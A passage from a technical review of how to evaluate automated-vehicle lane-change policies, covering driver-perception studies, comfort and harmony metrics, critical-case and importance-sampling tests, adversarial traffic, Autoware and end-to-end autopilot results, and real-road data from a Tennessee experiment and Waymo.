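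By the usual measures, the automated car did about as well as a person. The order in which the cars went differed only slightly between conditions, and Scarì and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in collisions. This is only weakly reassuring, because people had three collisions with each other and 11 with the automated car. With 200 trials in each condition, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 6% of the time.

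The participants spent longer looking at the automated car than at a human-driven one, and at the moment of merging they felt safe less often and unsafe more often with it. Thirteen of the 20 said that cars of different colours drove differently. One wrote that an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and others complained of abrupt changes in speed.

The drop in perceived safety was clearest when the participant was merging, so the study provides less evidence about drivers who have a car merge in front of them. Scarì and colleagues also left all 14 collisions out of the safety ratings, which probably makes the automated car seem safer than it felt to participants. The simulator had no mirrors, and the controller was an older design that the researchers had to retune, so the complaints may not apply to other automated cars. Still, the experiment shows that other drivers can notice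 a difference even when collision and merging figures are similar.

In *Analysis of Truck Driver Behavior to Design Different Lane Change Styles*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2020) asked twelve professional truck drivers to judge automated lane changes in a simulator with a moving platform. Each driver sat first in the automated truck and then in the truck behind it in the target lane. The automated truck used three driving styles, which required different distances to the surrounding trucks, based on how the drivers themselves had changed lanes. The table gives the average answers, from 1 to 5, to whether the lane change felt safe.

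| Style | Gap when judged from the automated truck | Rating from the automated truck | Rating from the truck behind, 65 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 45 m | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| Medium | 55 m | 3.08 | 3.75 |
| Conservative | 65 m | 3.83 | 3.75 |

The style made a statistically significant difference in the automated truck but not in the truck behind. The gaps are a simpler explanation for this than followers not caring how a vehicle changes lanes. In the automated truck, each style came with a different gap. From behind, the comparison in the table used the same 65 m gap for all three styles, so the drivers probably saw nearly the same manoeuvre each time. All the trucks in the target lane also drove at a constant speed, and twelve people are too few to detect a small difference.

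A better test would show people the same lane changes from both the ego vehicle and the follower. This is easy in simulation, because the tester can record an episode once and film it from each viewpoint. If people approve of a lane change when they see it from the ego vehicle but object when they see it from the follower, the policy is probably gaining comfort or time by making the drive worse for the follower.

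### Politeness, comfort and harmony scores

Asking people takes time, so many evaluations calculate a substitute. MOBIL's politeness factor is the oldest of those covered here, and it measures only acceleration. In the Delft experiment it was 0.5, and viewers still objected to the car cutting in. Van den Haak attributes this to the keep-right version of MOBIL, which ignores the follower in the right-hand lane when evaluating a move to the right. A driver can also find it rude when a car moves in close ahead, even if the driver doesn't have to brake.

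Comfort scores usually describe only the ego vehicle. *TGLD* (2025), a framework for lane-change decisions, measures comfort by the highest jerk. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) weights vibration by frequency, using a method based on an ISO standard. In its simulated scenario, the ego vehicle predicts that another car will change lanes and reacts about 2.5 s earlier than it otherwise would. Steering away cut peak braking by 91%, compared with 31.5% for braking early, and had the best estimated comfort. But if the ego vehicle steers into the next lane, the car behind it there may have to brake, which doesn't affect the score. The paper calls for measurements at the passenger's seat to find out how the scores relate to perceived comfort.

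Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Harmonious Reinforcement Learning*, try to include the surrounding traffic. Their method, CHRL, trains a policy to lower a "harmony cost":

$$C = 0.33\,C_{\text{safety}} + 0.33\,C_{\text{comfort}} + 0.33\,C_{\text{efficiency}}$$

The safety cost rises with differences in speed and with shorter gaps, including the gap to the new follower. The comfort cost is the sum of squared accelerations, and the efficiency cost is the squared difference between the ego vehicle's speed and the speed limit. Each cost is scaled by its range, and the three are then added with equal weights. This lets the ego vehicle offset a loss of safety with an equal gain in speed, and nobody asked drivers whether they would accept that exchange.

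Yang and colleagues judge the results by the spread of speeds among the vehicles from 80 m ahead of the ego vehicle to 20 m behind it, and count a smaller spread as more harmonious. For example, two cars at 30 and 22 m/s have an average deviation of 4 m/s. If the ego vehicle cuts in and forces the faster one down to 22 m/s, the deviation falls to zero. This counts as perfect harmony, even though the driver who had to brake is unlikely to see it that way. The measure needs to be read alongside average speed.

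The spread with CHRL was 75.4% lower than with human drivers. But the test cases were recorded lane changes with a minimum TTC under 6 s, so the comparison used some of the human drivers' riskier manoeuvres. In one of the two test sets, the surrounding vehicles also followed the IDM and MOBIL, which probably made their speeds more uniform than those of real drivers. CHRL improved the computed score, but no passenger or driver rated its lane changes.

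Before using a metric instead of asking people, a tester can calculate it for each lane change in a set of videos and compare it with the share of viewers who objected. In the Delft data, severity would have predicted objections only weakly, and TTC would not have predicted them at all.

### Whether human-like is the right standard

Another substitute is to measure how closely the policy drives like a person, on the grounds that other drivers expect human behaviour and plan around it. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, argue that an automated car should fit in with the local driving culture, and suggest that failing to may be part of why other drivers ran into early test vehicles. They measured that culture in Michigan from recordings that included 422,249 cut-ins.

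The recordings also show why copying people is a doubtful goal. On motorways, drivers in free-flowing traffic went well above the speed limit. Drivers kept an average time headway of 1.42 s, but a typical driver's shortest headways were about 0.44 s, too short to react if the car ahead brakes hard. A policy that matched the whole distribution of human headways would sometimes tailgate.

Cut-ins in the United States also leave little room. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) is a study of recordings that Waymo's automated cars made on motorways and main roads.

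| Gap that human drivers left behind them | In front of a human driver | In front of a Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 3,172 | 706 |
| Median gap | 9.57 m | 7.58 m |
| Under 10 m | 51.8% | 68.0% |
| Under 5 m | 14.4% | 9.1% |

These figures exaggerate how close people usually cut in, because the study counted only vehicles that entered within 25 m. The shorter gaps in front of Waymo cars were not clearly more dangerous. In 91.4% of those cases, the car cutting in was at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap was not closing. Still, a policy that copied these drivers would enter with less than 10 m behind it about half the time. There is also no single "human-like" standard, since people left different gaps depending on the kind of car behind them.

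Measures of human-likeness can ignore the gap between cars. Yang and colleagues define human-likeness as the average difference in speed between the policy and the human driver in the same recording, so a policy could match the speed exactly and still cut in twice as close. Viewers' ratings are no more precise. People watching a video seem to use "human-like" to mean little more than "good". The Delft agent scored 4.12 for human-likeness, but its lane changes at 120 km/h turned the car at up to 5.6 degrees per second, about nine times the average peak that Huang and colleagues measured on motorways.

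People appear to value a car that fits in with traffic. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, designed a car that copies nearby drivers when they all do the same thing and ignores them when they don't. In simulation, it swerved around a stalled car it couldn't detect because everyone else had swerved there. It also sped with the traffic and followed three cars off at the wrong exit. Survey respondents preferred it to a car that ignored other drivers, whether they imagined riding in it or driving near it, even when the collision example was left out. This is modest evidence, because a wrong exit is easier to forgive in a survey than on a real trip.

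Drivers in the merging experiment complained when they couldn't tell what the car intended to do. A policy can be predictable by signalling early and keeping a steady speed, without copying the short gaps that people leave. This suggests that human data is a good source for the timing and smoothness of a lane change, but the minimum gap should come from a safety limit.

### When people disagree

The average number of objections can hide strong disagreement among viewers. In the Delft experiment, the number of objections to the learned agent had a standard deviation of 7.61, twice its mean, because a small group pressed the key very often. If 95 of 100 viewers press once and the other five press 60 times each, the average is almost four objections per viewer. A few frequent pressers have much less effect on the share of viewers who objected at least once to a given lane change.

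An average rating can hide strong objections from a minority of passengers. A policy that everyone rates 4 has the same average as one that three-quarters of people rate 5 and a quarter rate 1, but the people who gave the second policy a 1 might refuse to ride again. Reports should include the full distribution of ratings, split by country and by experience with automated cars if the sample is large enough.

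One response to disagreement is to let passengers choose a driving style, as Wang and colleagues propose. This works well for choices that affect only the passenger, such as how quickly the vehicle accelerates on an empty road. But a bolder lane change leaves less room for the driver behind, who didn't choose it. The limits on gaps and forced braking should therefore be the same in every style, and the passenger's choice should apply only within them.

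No lane change will please every follower, so a tester can set a maximum share of people in the follower's seat who may object. This maximum can be lower for discretionary changes than for mandatory ones. The rule for trials without a failure also applies to objections. If none of 60 people objects to a lane change, up to 5% of similar drivers might still object.

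## Test rare and difficult lane changes

Lane changes rarely end in a crash because several things usually have to go wrong at once. Suppose the follower in the target lane is distracted in one lane change in 1,000, the gap is barely long enough in one in 100, and the new leader brakes hard in one in 100. If these events are independent, all three coincide once in ten million lane changes. A tester who simulates only ordinary traffic will spend nearly all the computing time on easy cases and need millions of trials to measure a low failure rate.

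Testers have three main ways to reach the difficult cases sooner, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

| Method | Source of the difficult cases | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cases | Calculated to be hard but survivable | Whether the policy fails when a safe action exists |
| Importance sampling | Ordinary traffic with dangerous behaviour made more common | An estimated crash rate, if the traffic model is right |
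| Adversarial traffic | Vehicles trained to make the policy fail | That a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen |

### Critical cases that are known to be survivable

Critical configuration testing (CCTest) puts the ego vehicle close to the boundary between situations where it should wait and those where it can safely go. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied it to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, which use neural networks to drive from sensor data.

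In the lane-change test, the ego vehicle approaches a stationary vehicle in its own lane at 4 m/s. The target lane has a follower approaching from behind and a stationary leader further on. Li and colleagues first measured how far each autopilot needs to stop from a given speed. They simulated it driving towards an obstacle and moved the obstacle further away until the vehicle stopped in time. The ego vehicle can safely change lanes if

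$$d_f \ge v_f\,t + B(v_f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_l \ge B(v_e)$$

where $d_f$ is the follower's distance from the point where the two paths meet, $v_f$ is its speed, $t$ is the time the lane change takes, and $B$ is the stopping distance from a given speed. The leader is $d_l$ beyond the end of the manoeuvre, where the ego vehicle is travelling at $v_e$.

For InterFuser, the lane change covers 13.5 m, which takes 3.4 s at 4 m/s. A follower at InterFuser's top speed of 5 m/s travels 16.9 m in that time and needs another 2.3 m to stop, so it must start at least 19.2 m away. The leader must be at least 1.9 m beyond the end of the manoeuvre. If either vehicle is closer, the ego vehicle can still stop safely in its lane, because it starts exactly one stopping distance from the stationary vehicle ahead.

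A copy of the same autopilot drives the follower, so a collision can't be blamed on a different driver model. However, Li and colleagues measured the stopping distances with an obstacle straight ahead. An autopilot may react later to a vehicle that moves over from the next lane, so some of the cases closest to the boundary may not be survivable.

They ran each case five times and varied the distances to the follower and the leader. The table combines InterFuser's runs across all leader distances.

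| Distance to the follower | InterFuser's result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 8 crashes in 205 runs, otherwise waited safely |
| 15 m | Crashed in most runs |
| 19.2 m | 23 crashes in 75 runs |
| 20 m | 9 crashes in 75 runs |
| 25 m | 11 crashes in 75 runs |
| 30 to 40 m | No crashes in 225 runs |

At 15 m, InterFuser should have waited, but it usually changed lanes and the follower hit it. At 20 m and 25 m it had enough room, and the crashes happened mainly after the lane change, when the copy of InterFuser behind it failed to follow safely. A tester who tried only 5 m and 40 m would have found no crashes.

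The verdicts also varied between repeats of the same case. With the follower at 19.2 m and the leader at 400 m, InterFuser crashed in four runs out of five. With the leader at 320 m, which should be slightly harder, it never crashed. Li and colleagues found that CARLA, the simulator they used, can produce different sensor data for the same situation. Near the boundary, even five repeats can miss a failure, since a case with a 20% chance of a crash in each run will pass all five about a third of the time.

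MILE had no crashes in the lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. To find out why, Li and colleagues gave it two easier tasks. It could not overtake a stationary vehicle on an otherwise empty road, or follow a route into the next lane with no other vehicles around. LMDrive failed in the same way. Both would have looked safer than InterFuser if judged on collisions alone. CCTest detects this failure because it labels waiting as "overcautious" wherever the ego vehicle could safely have gone.

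Transfuser never changed lanes either, but its result is less informative because the test started it 1.9 m from a stationary vehicle ahead, and it needed a gap of at least 45 m to change lanes.

The four autopilots had top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 m/s (14 to 23 km/h), so these results are weak evidence about motorway driving. CCTest also misses faults in easy situations. For example, InterFuser and MILE did well in the critical cases at traffic lights, but extra checks showed that both drove through red lights.

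### How the verdicts differed from CARLA Leaderboard scores

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public ranking of autopilots that drive set routes through simulated towns, with ordinary traffic and scripted hazards. The score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. Li and colleagues tested the same four autopilots on four sets of Leaderboard routes. The last column of the table counts only collisions in ordinary traffic, without the scripted hazards.

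| Autopilot | Lane changes in CCTest | Average Leaderboard score | Lane-change collisions it caused on the Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Crashed near the boundary | 67 | 8 |
| Transfuser | Never changed lanes | 63 | 14 |
| MILE | Never changed lanes | 38 | 5 |
| LMDrive | Never changed lanes | 30 | 0 |

InterFuser has the best Leaderboard score of the four autopilots, although it is the only one that crashed while changing lanes in CCTest. This can happen because the Leaderboard gives points for finishing the route, and an autopilot that cannot change lanes will often get stuck or go the wrong way. But the score is a poor guide to safety. Transfuser came second despite causing 37 of the autopilots' 79 at-fault collisions in ordinary traffic.

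Multiplying progress by penalties can also give very different driving models nearly the same score. On one set of routes, MILE scored 19.3 and LMDrive 19.5. MILE completed 91% of the distance, but penalties for its offences cut its score to about a fifth of that. LMDrive committed far fewer offences but completed only 24% of the distance.

MILE's five lane-change collisions are hard to reconcile with its failure to change lanes in CCTest. Presumably it sometimes left its lane on the longer routes, in which case "never changes lanes" would describe only its behaviour on the test road.

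Testing on the Leaderboard revealed few problems in difficult lane changes, partly because its routes include few such lane changes. The scripted lane change around a slow lead vehicle occurs only three times in the four sets of routes. The Leaderboard also lowers the score for any collision, whoever caused it. Background vehicles were at fault in 25 of the 104 collisions in ordinary traffic. Some of the scripted hazards may be impossible to avoid, such as a cyclist who crosses at 10 m/s and rides into the side of the ego vehicle.

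### Importance sampling

Neither CCTest nor the Leaderboard estimates how often a policy would crash on a real road. Importance sampling does. It corrects for the extra danger in the simulated traffic by giving each run a weight $w$, which is the probability of its conditions in ordinary traffic divided by their probability in the altered traffic. If the tester makes distracted followers 1,000 times as common, a run with one has a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate over $n$ runs is

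$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failed runs}} w$$

Suppose a policy fails in one lane change in 100,000, and the tester wants a standard error of 10% of that rate. With a failure rate $p$ and a relative error $\beta$, ordinary simulation needs

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,\beta^2} = \frac{0.99999}{0.00001 \times 0.1^2} \approx 10 \text{ million runs}$$

which would contain about 100 failures. Now suppose the tester alters the traffic so that one run in ten fails, and each failed run has a weight of 0.0001. The average is still 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in 100,000. The number of runs needed is

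$$n = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(\frac{0.1 \times 0.0001^2}{0.00001^2} - 1\right) = 100 \times (10 - 1) = 900$$

These 900 runs contain about 90 failures, nearly as many as the ten million ordinary runs. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% requires 3.84 times as many runs with either method, or about 38 million ordinary runs compared with 3,500 of these.

The saving depends on the failed runs having similar weights. If 89 of the 90 failures have a weight of 0.0001 and the other has a weight of 0.01, that run contributes more than the rest combined and doubles the estimate. A large weight means the failure is more common in ordinary traffic than the altered traffic suggests, so the tester probably made the wrong events more common. A report should therefore give the largest weight and its share of the total.

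Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used the method to test how a simulated vehicle with automatic emergency braking responds when human drivers cut in. They fitted distributions to the speeds, gaps and times to collision in about 174,000 lane changes recorded in Michigan in which the gap was closing. They then simulated 500 cut-ins at a time, shifted the distributions towards the cut-ins that ended in a crash, and repeated the process.

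Estimating the crash rate to within 20%, with 80% confidence, took 4,020 simulated miles. Ordinary driving would have required 47.1 million miles, or about 6.2 million cut-ins. This implies roughly one crash per 150,000 cut-ins.

Part of the saving came from leaving out the driving between cut-ins, which averaged 7.6 miles. In a similar test that counted close conflicts instead of crashes, the altered distributions cut the number of simulated cut-ins by a factor of 16, from about 5,900 to 364, while the distance fell by a factor of 2,770. Readers comparing such figures should check whether "times faster" refers to runs or miles.

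The ego vehicle in this study stayed in its lane. A tester could use the same method on the ego vehicle's own lane changes by making slow reactions more common among followers in the target lane, or by having more of them speed up as the ego vehicle moves over.

### From one cut-in to a whole road

A cut-in described by three numbers is fairly easy to alter. Continuous traffic is harder because many vehicles make decisions at every step, and the weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios for all those decisions. Small changes to every vehicle's behaviour can make the weights useless. Over 200 decisions, for example, ratios of 1.05 multiply to about 17,000 and ratios of 0.95 to about 0.00004.

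To test rare and difficult lane changes, a simulation can leave most of the traffic alone and alter only the few decisions that could cause a crash. In Feng and colleagues' *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), background vehicles learn through trial and error when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Most steps in ordinary driving are harmless and provide almost no information about crashes, so dense reinforcement learning removes them from the training data and the vehicles learn from the critical moments. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also uses the technique.

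*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. At each step, the test program estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to make a manoeuvre that leads to a crash. It selects the most dangerous vehicle and makes its dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as likely. The other vehicles behave normally.

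In about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about one crash per 333,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times as high. The estimate leaves out laps in which the software got stuck, so it doesn't measure how often the software completes a trip.

### What goes wrong if the traffic model is wrong

The weights correct for the tester's changes to the traffic model, but they can't correct errors in the model. Suppose followers speed up to close the gap ten times as often on real roads as in the model, and these followers cause all of the policy's crashes. The true failure rate is then one in 10,000, but the 900 runs in the example still give an estimate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of 10%. If the model has no such followers, the tester can't produce them by making the model's existing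 dangerous behaviour more common.

Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic shows how hard it is to check a model. Their simulated drivers follow the IDM and SUMO's standard lane-change rules, which are designed to avoid crashes. To make crashes possible, the researchers gave each driver a small chance of temporarily ignoring other vehicles, signals or signs. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

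This match offers only limited reassurance, because Liu and colleagues used the same crash records to set the chance of inattention. The total could also be right because too many distracted drivers offset a lack of aggressive ones. That would matter for lane changes, since a policy that copes well with distracted followers may do badly with one who has noticed the ego vehicle and refuses to let it in. They acknowledge that simulating human driving realistically over long periods is still a major challenge.

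Testers can check how much the estimated crash rate depends on the traffic model without running new simulations. They can recalculate the weights for the same runs using a second traffic model, as long as the altered traffic included everything that can cause a failure in that model. If a plausible change in how often followers speed up raises the crash rate from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000, the report should give that range as well as the much narrower statistical interval.

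### Adversarial traffic

An adversarial test searches directly for failures, without trying to reproduce ordinary traffic. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to endanger the vehicle under test. A single adversary tends to find one weakness and exploit it repeatedly, so they trained several and grouped the results into attack patterns. The tested vehicles did significantly worse in this traffic, and the patterns can help a developer work out why.

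The share of adversarial episodes that end in a crash depends on how long the adversary trained and what the tester let it do, so it is not useful as a crash rate. A rise from 20% to 60% could mean that the policy got worse or that the adversary got better. The share can help compare two policies, but if each faces an adversary trained specifically against it, a difference may only reflect that one adversary learned more than the other. Testing both policies against the same collection of adversaries is fairer.

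The bigger problem is that some crashes are impossible to avoid. Suppose the ego vehicle has just entered the target lane, 10 m ahead of a follower at the same speed. The follower accelerates at 3 m/s², and a leader close ahead prevents the ego vehicle from speeding up. The gap closes in

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10}{3}} = 2.6 \text{ s}$$

The ego vehicle might have time to return to its old lane. But if the adversary also controls a second vehicle and has moved it alongside into that space, the ego vehicle has no room to escape. An adversary rewarded only for crashes will learn tactics like this, and every policy will fail against it.

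Limiting the adversary's acceleration and penalizing it for breaking traffic rules prevent the crudest attacks. The vehicle under test may still be unable to avoid a collision, because several vehicles can trap it without any of them doing anything extreme.

### Autoware's results in the hardest survivable cases

Liu and colleagues excluded unavoidable crashes before the test. In a second assessment of Autoware, modelled on a driving test, they used 14 types of situation, including a vehicle cutting in. For each possible cut-in, they calculated how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake and compared this with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They dropped the trivial cases and those that required harder braking than any human driver had used. In the hardest remaining cases, the ego vehicle had to brake harder than about 99% of the human drivers did.

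This filter is sensible, but it is based on what people have done rather than on what is physically possible. An automated vehicle could survive some of the excluded cases by reacting faster than a person. The simulated drivers also kept to a fixed speed and path, so, like replayed traffic, they could not react to Autoware.

Autoware passed six of the 14 situations. It failed on cut-ins, with crashes in 14 of 46 cases.

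| Situation | Cases | Cases with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Vehicle drifts out of its lane, same direction | 46 | 7 |
| Vehicle drifts out of its lane, oncoming | 51 | 51 |
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0 |
| All 14 situations | 723 | 224 |

Autoware passed only six of 14 situations, although it survived 69% of all cases in the same test. The first result is lower because Liu and colleagues ran each case three times and failed Autoware on a whole situation if it crashed even once. This rule gets stricter as the number of runs increases. If the runs were independent, a policy that crashed in 1% of them would pass all 138 cut-in runs only 25% of the time. But Autoware failed 14 cases, which is far too many to blame on the rule.

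Autoware received the exact positions of the other vehicles, so mistakes in detecting them can't explain the crashes. In at least one situation, when another vehicle turned left across its path, Autoware braked too gently. Avoiding the crash required braking at more than 4.3 m/s², but Autoware never exceeded 3 m/s². A developer can fix this kind of fault without retraining anything. The version tested is no longer current, and Autoware's developers have fixed one bug that Liu and colleagues reported.

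None of the 14 situations required Autoware itself to change lanes, so even a perfect result would not have shown that it could. There is some reason to doubt that it can, because when Li and colleagues compared their results with earlier CCTest results for four conventional autopilots, Autoware was the only one of the four that was overcautious in lane changes.

Tests should include ordinary cases as well as the hardest ones. Autoware hit a pedestrian who started crossing 14.7 m ahead, a scenario Liu and colleagues classed as low risk. They cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

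### Deciding whether a crash was avoidable

When an adversary finds a crash during one of the ego vehicle's own lane changes, the tester can rewind the simulation and try other actions. Reasonable ones to try are braking, aborting the lane change, completing it faster, and not starting it at all. The tester should try each action from several moments, such as one, two and four seconds before the crash. If any of them prevents the crash, the crash was avoidable. If none does, an action the tester didn't try might still have prevented it.

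How far back to go is partly a judgement about responsibility. Staying in lane from the start would prevent almost any crash, but a policy based on that rule would never change lanes. The tester should therefore count a crash against the decision to change lanes only if the ego vehicle could have detected the danger at the time, for example because the gap was already too short or the follower was already speeding up.

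Who caused a crash and whether it was avoidable are also separate questions. In one of its crashes, Autoware had the right of way on a roundabout and failed to slow down for a driver who showed no sign of stopping. The other driver was at fault, but a careful human in Autoware's place would probably have braked. Recording fault and avoidability separately lets readers apply either standard.

The tester can then look for the avoidable crashes in the importance-sampled runs and use the weights to estimate how often each kind would happen in ordinary traffic. The tester should fix a crash that only requires the following driver to react slowly before any further testing, but can leave one that requires three drivers to misbehave within the same second until later.

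## Check the simulated results against real roads

A simulated crash rate depends on how the simulator models traffic, sensors and brakes, and only measurements from real vehicles can show whether it holds on a road. The learned lane-change policies in the tests described so far drove only simulated cars. The closest road evidence comes from commercial driver-assistance systems and driverless fleets. Both combine sensors, planning software and safety checks, so it is hard to attribute their results to any one part.

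### What the simulator leaves out

Many simulators give the policy the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, while a real car has to estimate them. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 28 m/s and measures the follower's speed as 31 m/s when it is really 33 m/s. The Regulation 171 formula gives a minimum gap of 34 m for the measured speed and 39 m for the true speed. A policy that applies the formula correctly to the measured speed could therefore cut in up to 5 m too close.

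A real car can also misidentify an object. Zoox, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists mislabelled double-parked vehicles among the causes. The ego vehicle should go around a double-parked car but wait behind one that is queuing at a red light. If the simulator supplies the correct label, the policy doesn't have to distinguish between the two.

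Hidden vehicles cause a similar problem. A motorcycle behind a van in the target lane appears in the simulator's list of vehicles, but a real sensor may not detect the motorcycle until it pulls out. If it is then 30 m behind the autonomous car and closing at 10 m/s, it will reach the car in three seconds, which is less time than most lane changes take.

Any delay between a sensor reading and the car's response reduces the gap to a faster car behind. If the delay is half a second, a follower closing at 8 m/s gains 4 m. Language models can take much longer to respond. GPT-4o averaged 5.56 s per answer in SanDRA's tests, and a real car at 25 m/s would travel 139 m in that time.

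The road surface limits how hard vehicles can brake. If rain lowers the limit from 8 to 4 m/s², the distance a following car needs to brake away a closing speed of 8 m/s doubles from 4 m to 8 m, not counting its reaction time. A policy that has driven only on dry roads has not been trained to leave the extra room.

Simulated drivers also communicate very little. When the ego vehicle's indicator starts flashing, a real driver may slow down to let it in or speed up to keep it out. A follower that uses the IDM and MOBIL can't react to the indicator because their formulas contain no term for it.

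A tester can add these effects to the simulator one at a time and then together, because they often coincide. Rain, for example, makes the road slippery and also degrades the sensors. The failure rate might rise from 1% to 1.2% with sensor errors and to 1.3% with extra delay, but to 4% with both. Adding the two separate increases would have given an estimate of only about 1.5%.

### Whether the simulator agrees with itself

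Before comparing a simulator with a road, the tester should check that repeating a run produces the same result. CARLA did not always do so in the InterFuser tests. If the smallest gap varies by 2 m between identical runs, a 1 m difference between two policies may be due to chance.

Results can also differ between simulators, or between settings of the same one, as with SUMO's step length and the learned traffic in nuPlan. A result is more believable if it holds across such changes. But two simulators can give the same result because both contain the same error, for example if both use IDM followers that brake instantly.

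A stronger check is to recreate real lane changes. The tester moves the ego vehicle along its recorded path, lets the simulated follower react, and compares the simulated follower's braking with the real follower's. Some of the recordings should be kept out of the simulator's calibration, because otherwise the check may show only that the simulator can reproduce data it was fitted to.

### The Tennessee experiment

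The Joint Research Centre of the European Commission and Vanderbilt University collected suitable recordings in autumn 2024. For a week, Mattas and colleagues ran six cars with driver-assistance systems along a four-mile section of Interstate 24 near Nashville, in ordinary traffic. Each car carried a safety driver, at least one passenger who took notes, three cameras and precise satellite positioning.

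Five of the cars could change lanes by themselves on that road. Usually the driver requested the change and the system carried it out. One car could also suggest a change and wait for the driver to confirm it, and another could start one without confirmation. The results show how commercial software changes lanes and how real following drivers respond, both of which a simulator has to reproduce accurately. They are not direct evidence about learned policies, because all five cars used driver-assistance systems under human supervision.

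Mattas and colleagues extracted 692 lane changes, some manual and some assisted. They left out sideways movements of less than 3 m and changes in which the sideways speed did not start and finish near zero. These filters removed noise, but also many double lane changes, manual changes in which the driver edged over while negotiating for space, and possibly some aborted changes. The data therefore can't provide a success rate, and they underrepresent negotiation for space, which simulators also lack.

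The assisted changes were very consistent. Each car followed nearly the same sideways path every time, whatever its forward speed, while the human drivers varied more. Mattas and colleagues fitted the sideways speed $u$ at time $t$ with a curve that rises to a peak and falls more slowly:

$$u = \frac{a}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-c}{w}\right)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the peak sideways speed and $c$ is the time of the peak. The width $w$ has one value before the peak and a larger one after it. Adding the two widths gives the duration, and the slope of the curve gives the peak sideways acceleration.

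| Car | Peak sideways speed | Duration of the fitted curve | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 m/s | 8.4 s | 0.38 m/s² |
| B | 0.77 m/s | 10.0 s | 0.29 m/s² |
| C | 0.91 m/s | 8.0 s | 0.42 m/s² |
| D | 1.34 m/s | 5.6 s | 0.80 m/s² |
| E | 0.87 m/s | 8.9 s | 0.39 m/s² |

Both agents in the Delft experiment changed lanes in 2.5 s with a peak acceleration of 3.2 m/s², four times that of the most assertive car here. The duration of a lane change affects other drivers as well as comfort. If a follower is closing at 5 m/s and doesn't brake, the gap shrinks by 12.5 m during a 2.5-second lane change and by 40 m during an 8-second one. A tester can put the fitted curve into the simulator and check whether the policy still chooses safe gaps. None of the drivers or passengers described Car D's quick changes as uncomfortable or unsafe.

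In 161 of the 692 lane changes, another instrumented car was in the target lane, less than 100 m behind. Mattas and colleagues arranged many of these by having one car drive near where another would change lanes. Only cars A, B and C provided enough data to analyse.

Human drivers and assistance systems both often started lane changes with less room than the Regulation 171 distance. The regulation doesn't apply in the United States, so these lane changes didn't break a rule. Car C met the distance most often. The comparison may be lenient because it uses the gap when the car began to move sideways rather than when its front tyre reached the lane marking. On car A's fitted path, a car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane takes nearly three seconds to reach the marking. A follower closing at 5 m/s would gain 14 m in that time unless it slowed down.

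Real followers braked less often than expected under the regulation or the Fuzzy Safety Model, so in this respect the simulation was too pessimistic. But the followers in the experiment were safety drivers on the research team, in radio or telephone contact with the others, and probably expected someone to move in ahead of them. An ordinary driver might have reacted later and braked harder.

One assisted lane change by car A was much worse than the rest. The model graded it as hard, the real car behind braked at more than 3 m/s², and the people in the cars said at the time that it was unsafe. It was the only assisted change with braking that hard. Even if all 161 changes had been assisted, one such case would be consistent with a long-run rate of up to about 3%.

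Mattas and colleagues were driving among the public, so they did not try to repeat the lane change. They point out that the system behaves consistently, so its owners presumably experience similar lane changes. The supervising driver is supposed to prevent them, but may have come to trust the system too much. Simulation is the right place to repeat such a case, because a tester can start from the recorded positions, vary the gap and the follower's reaction time, and find out how close the lane change came to a crash.

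### Which crashes driverless cars cause

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has far more road data than any experiment. It reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had about 50.

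With a count of only three, chance alone leaves the true reduction uncertain, from about 82% to 99%. This is still strong evidence that the cars are safer overall, but it is weak evidence about lane changes because the total includes every kind of driving. The company's comparison also counts crashes regardless of fault.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 and groups them by what happened.

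| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Hit from behind while stopped at a sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Hit from behind while moving | 13 |
| Hit from behind while yielding | 6 |
| Hit from behind after stopping for a passenger | 4 |
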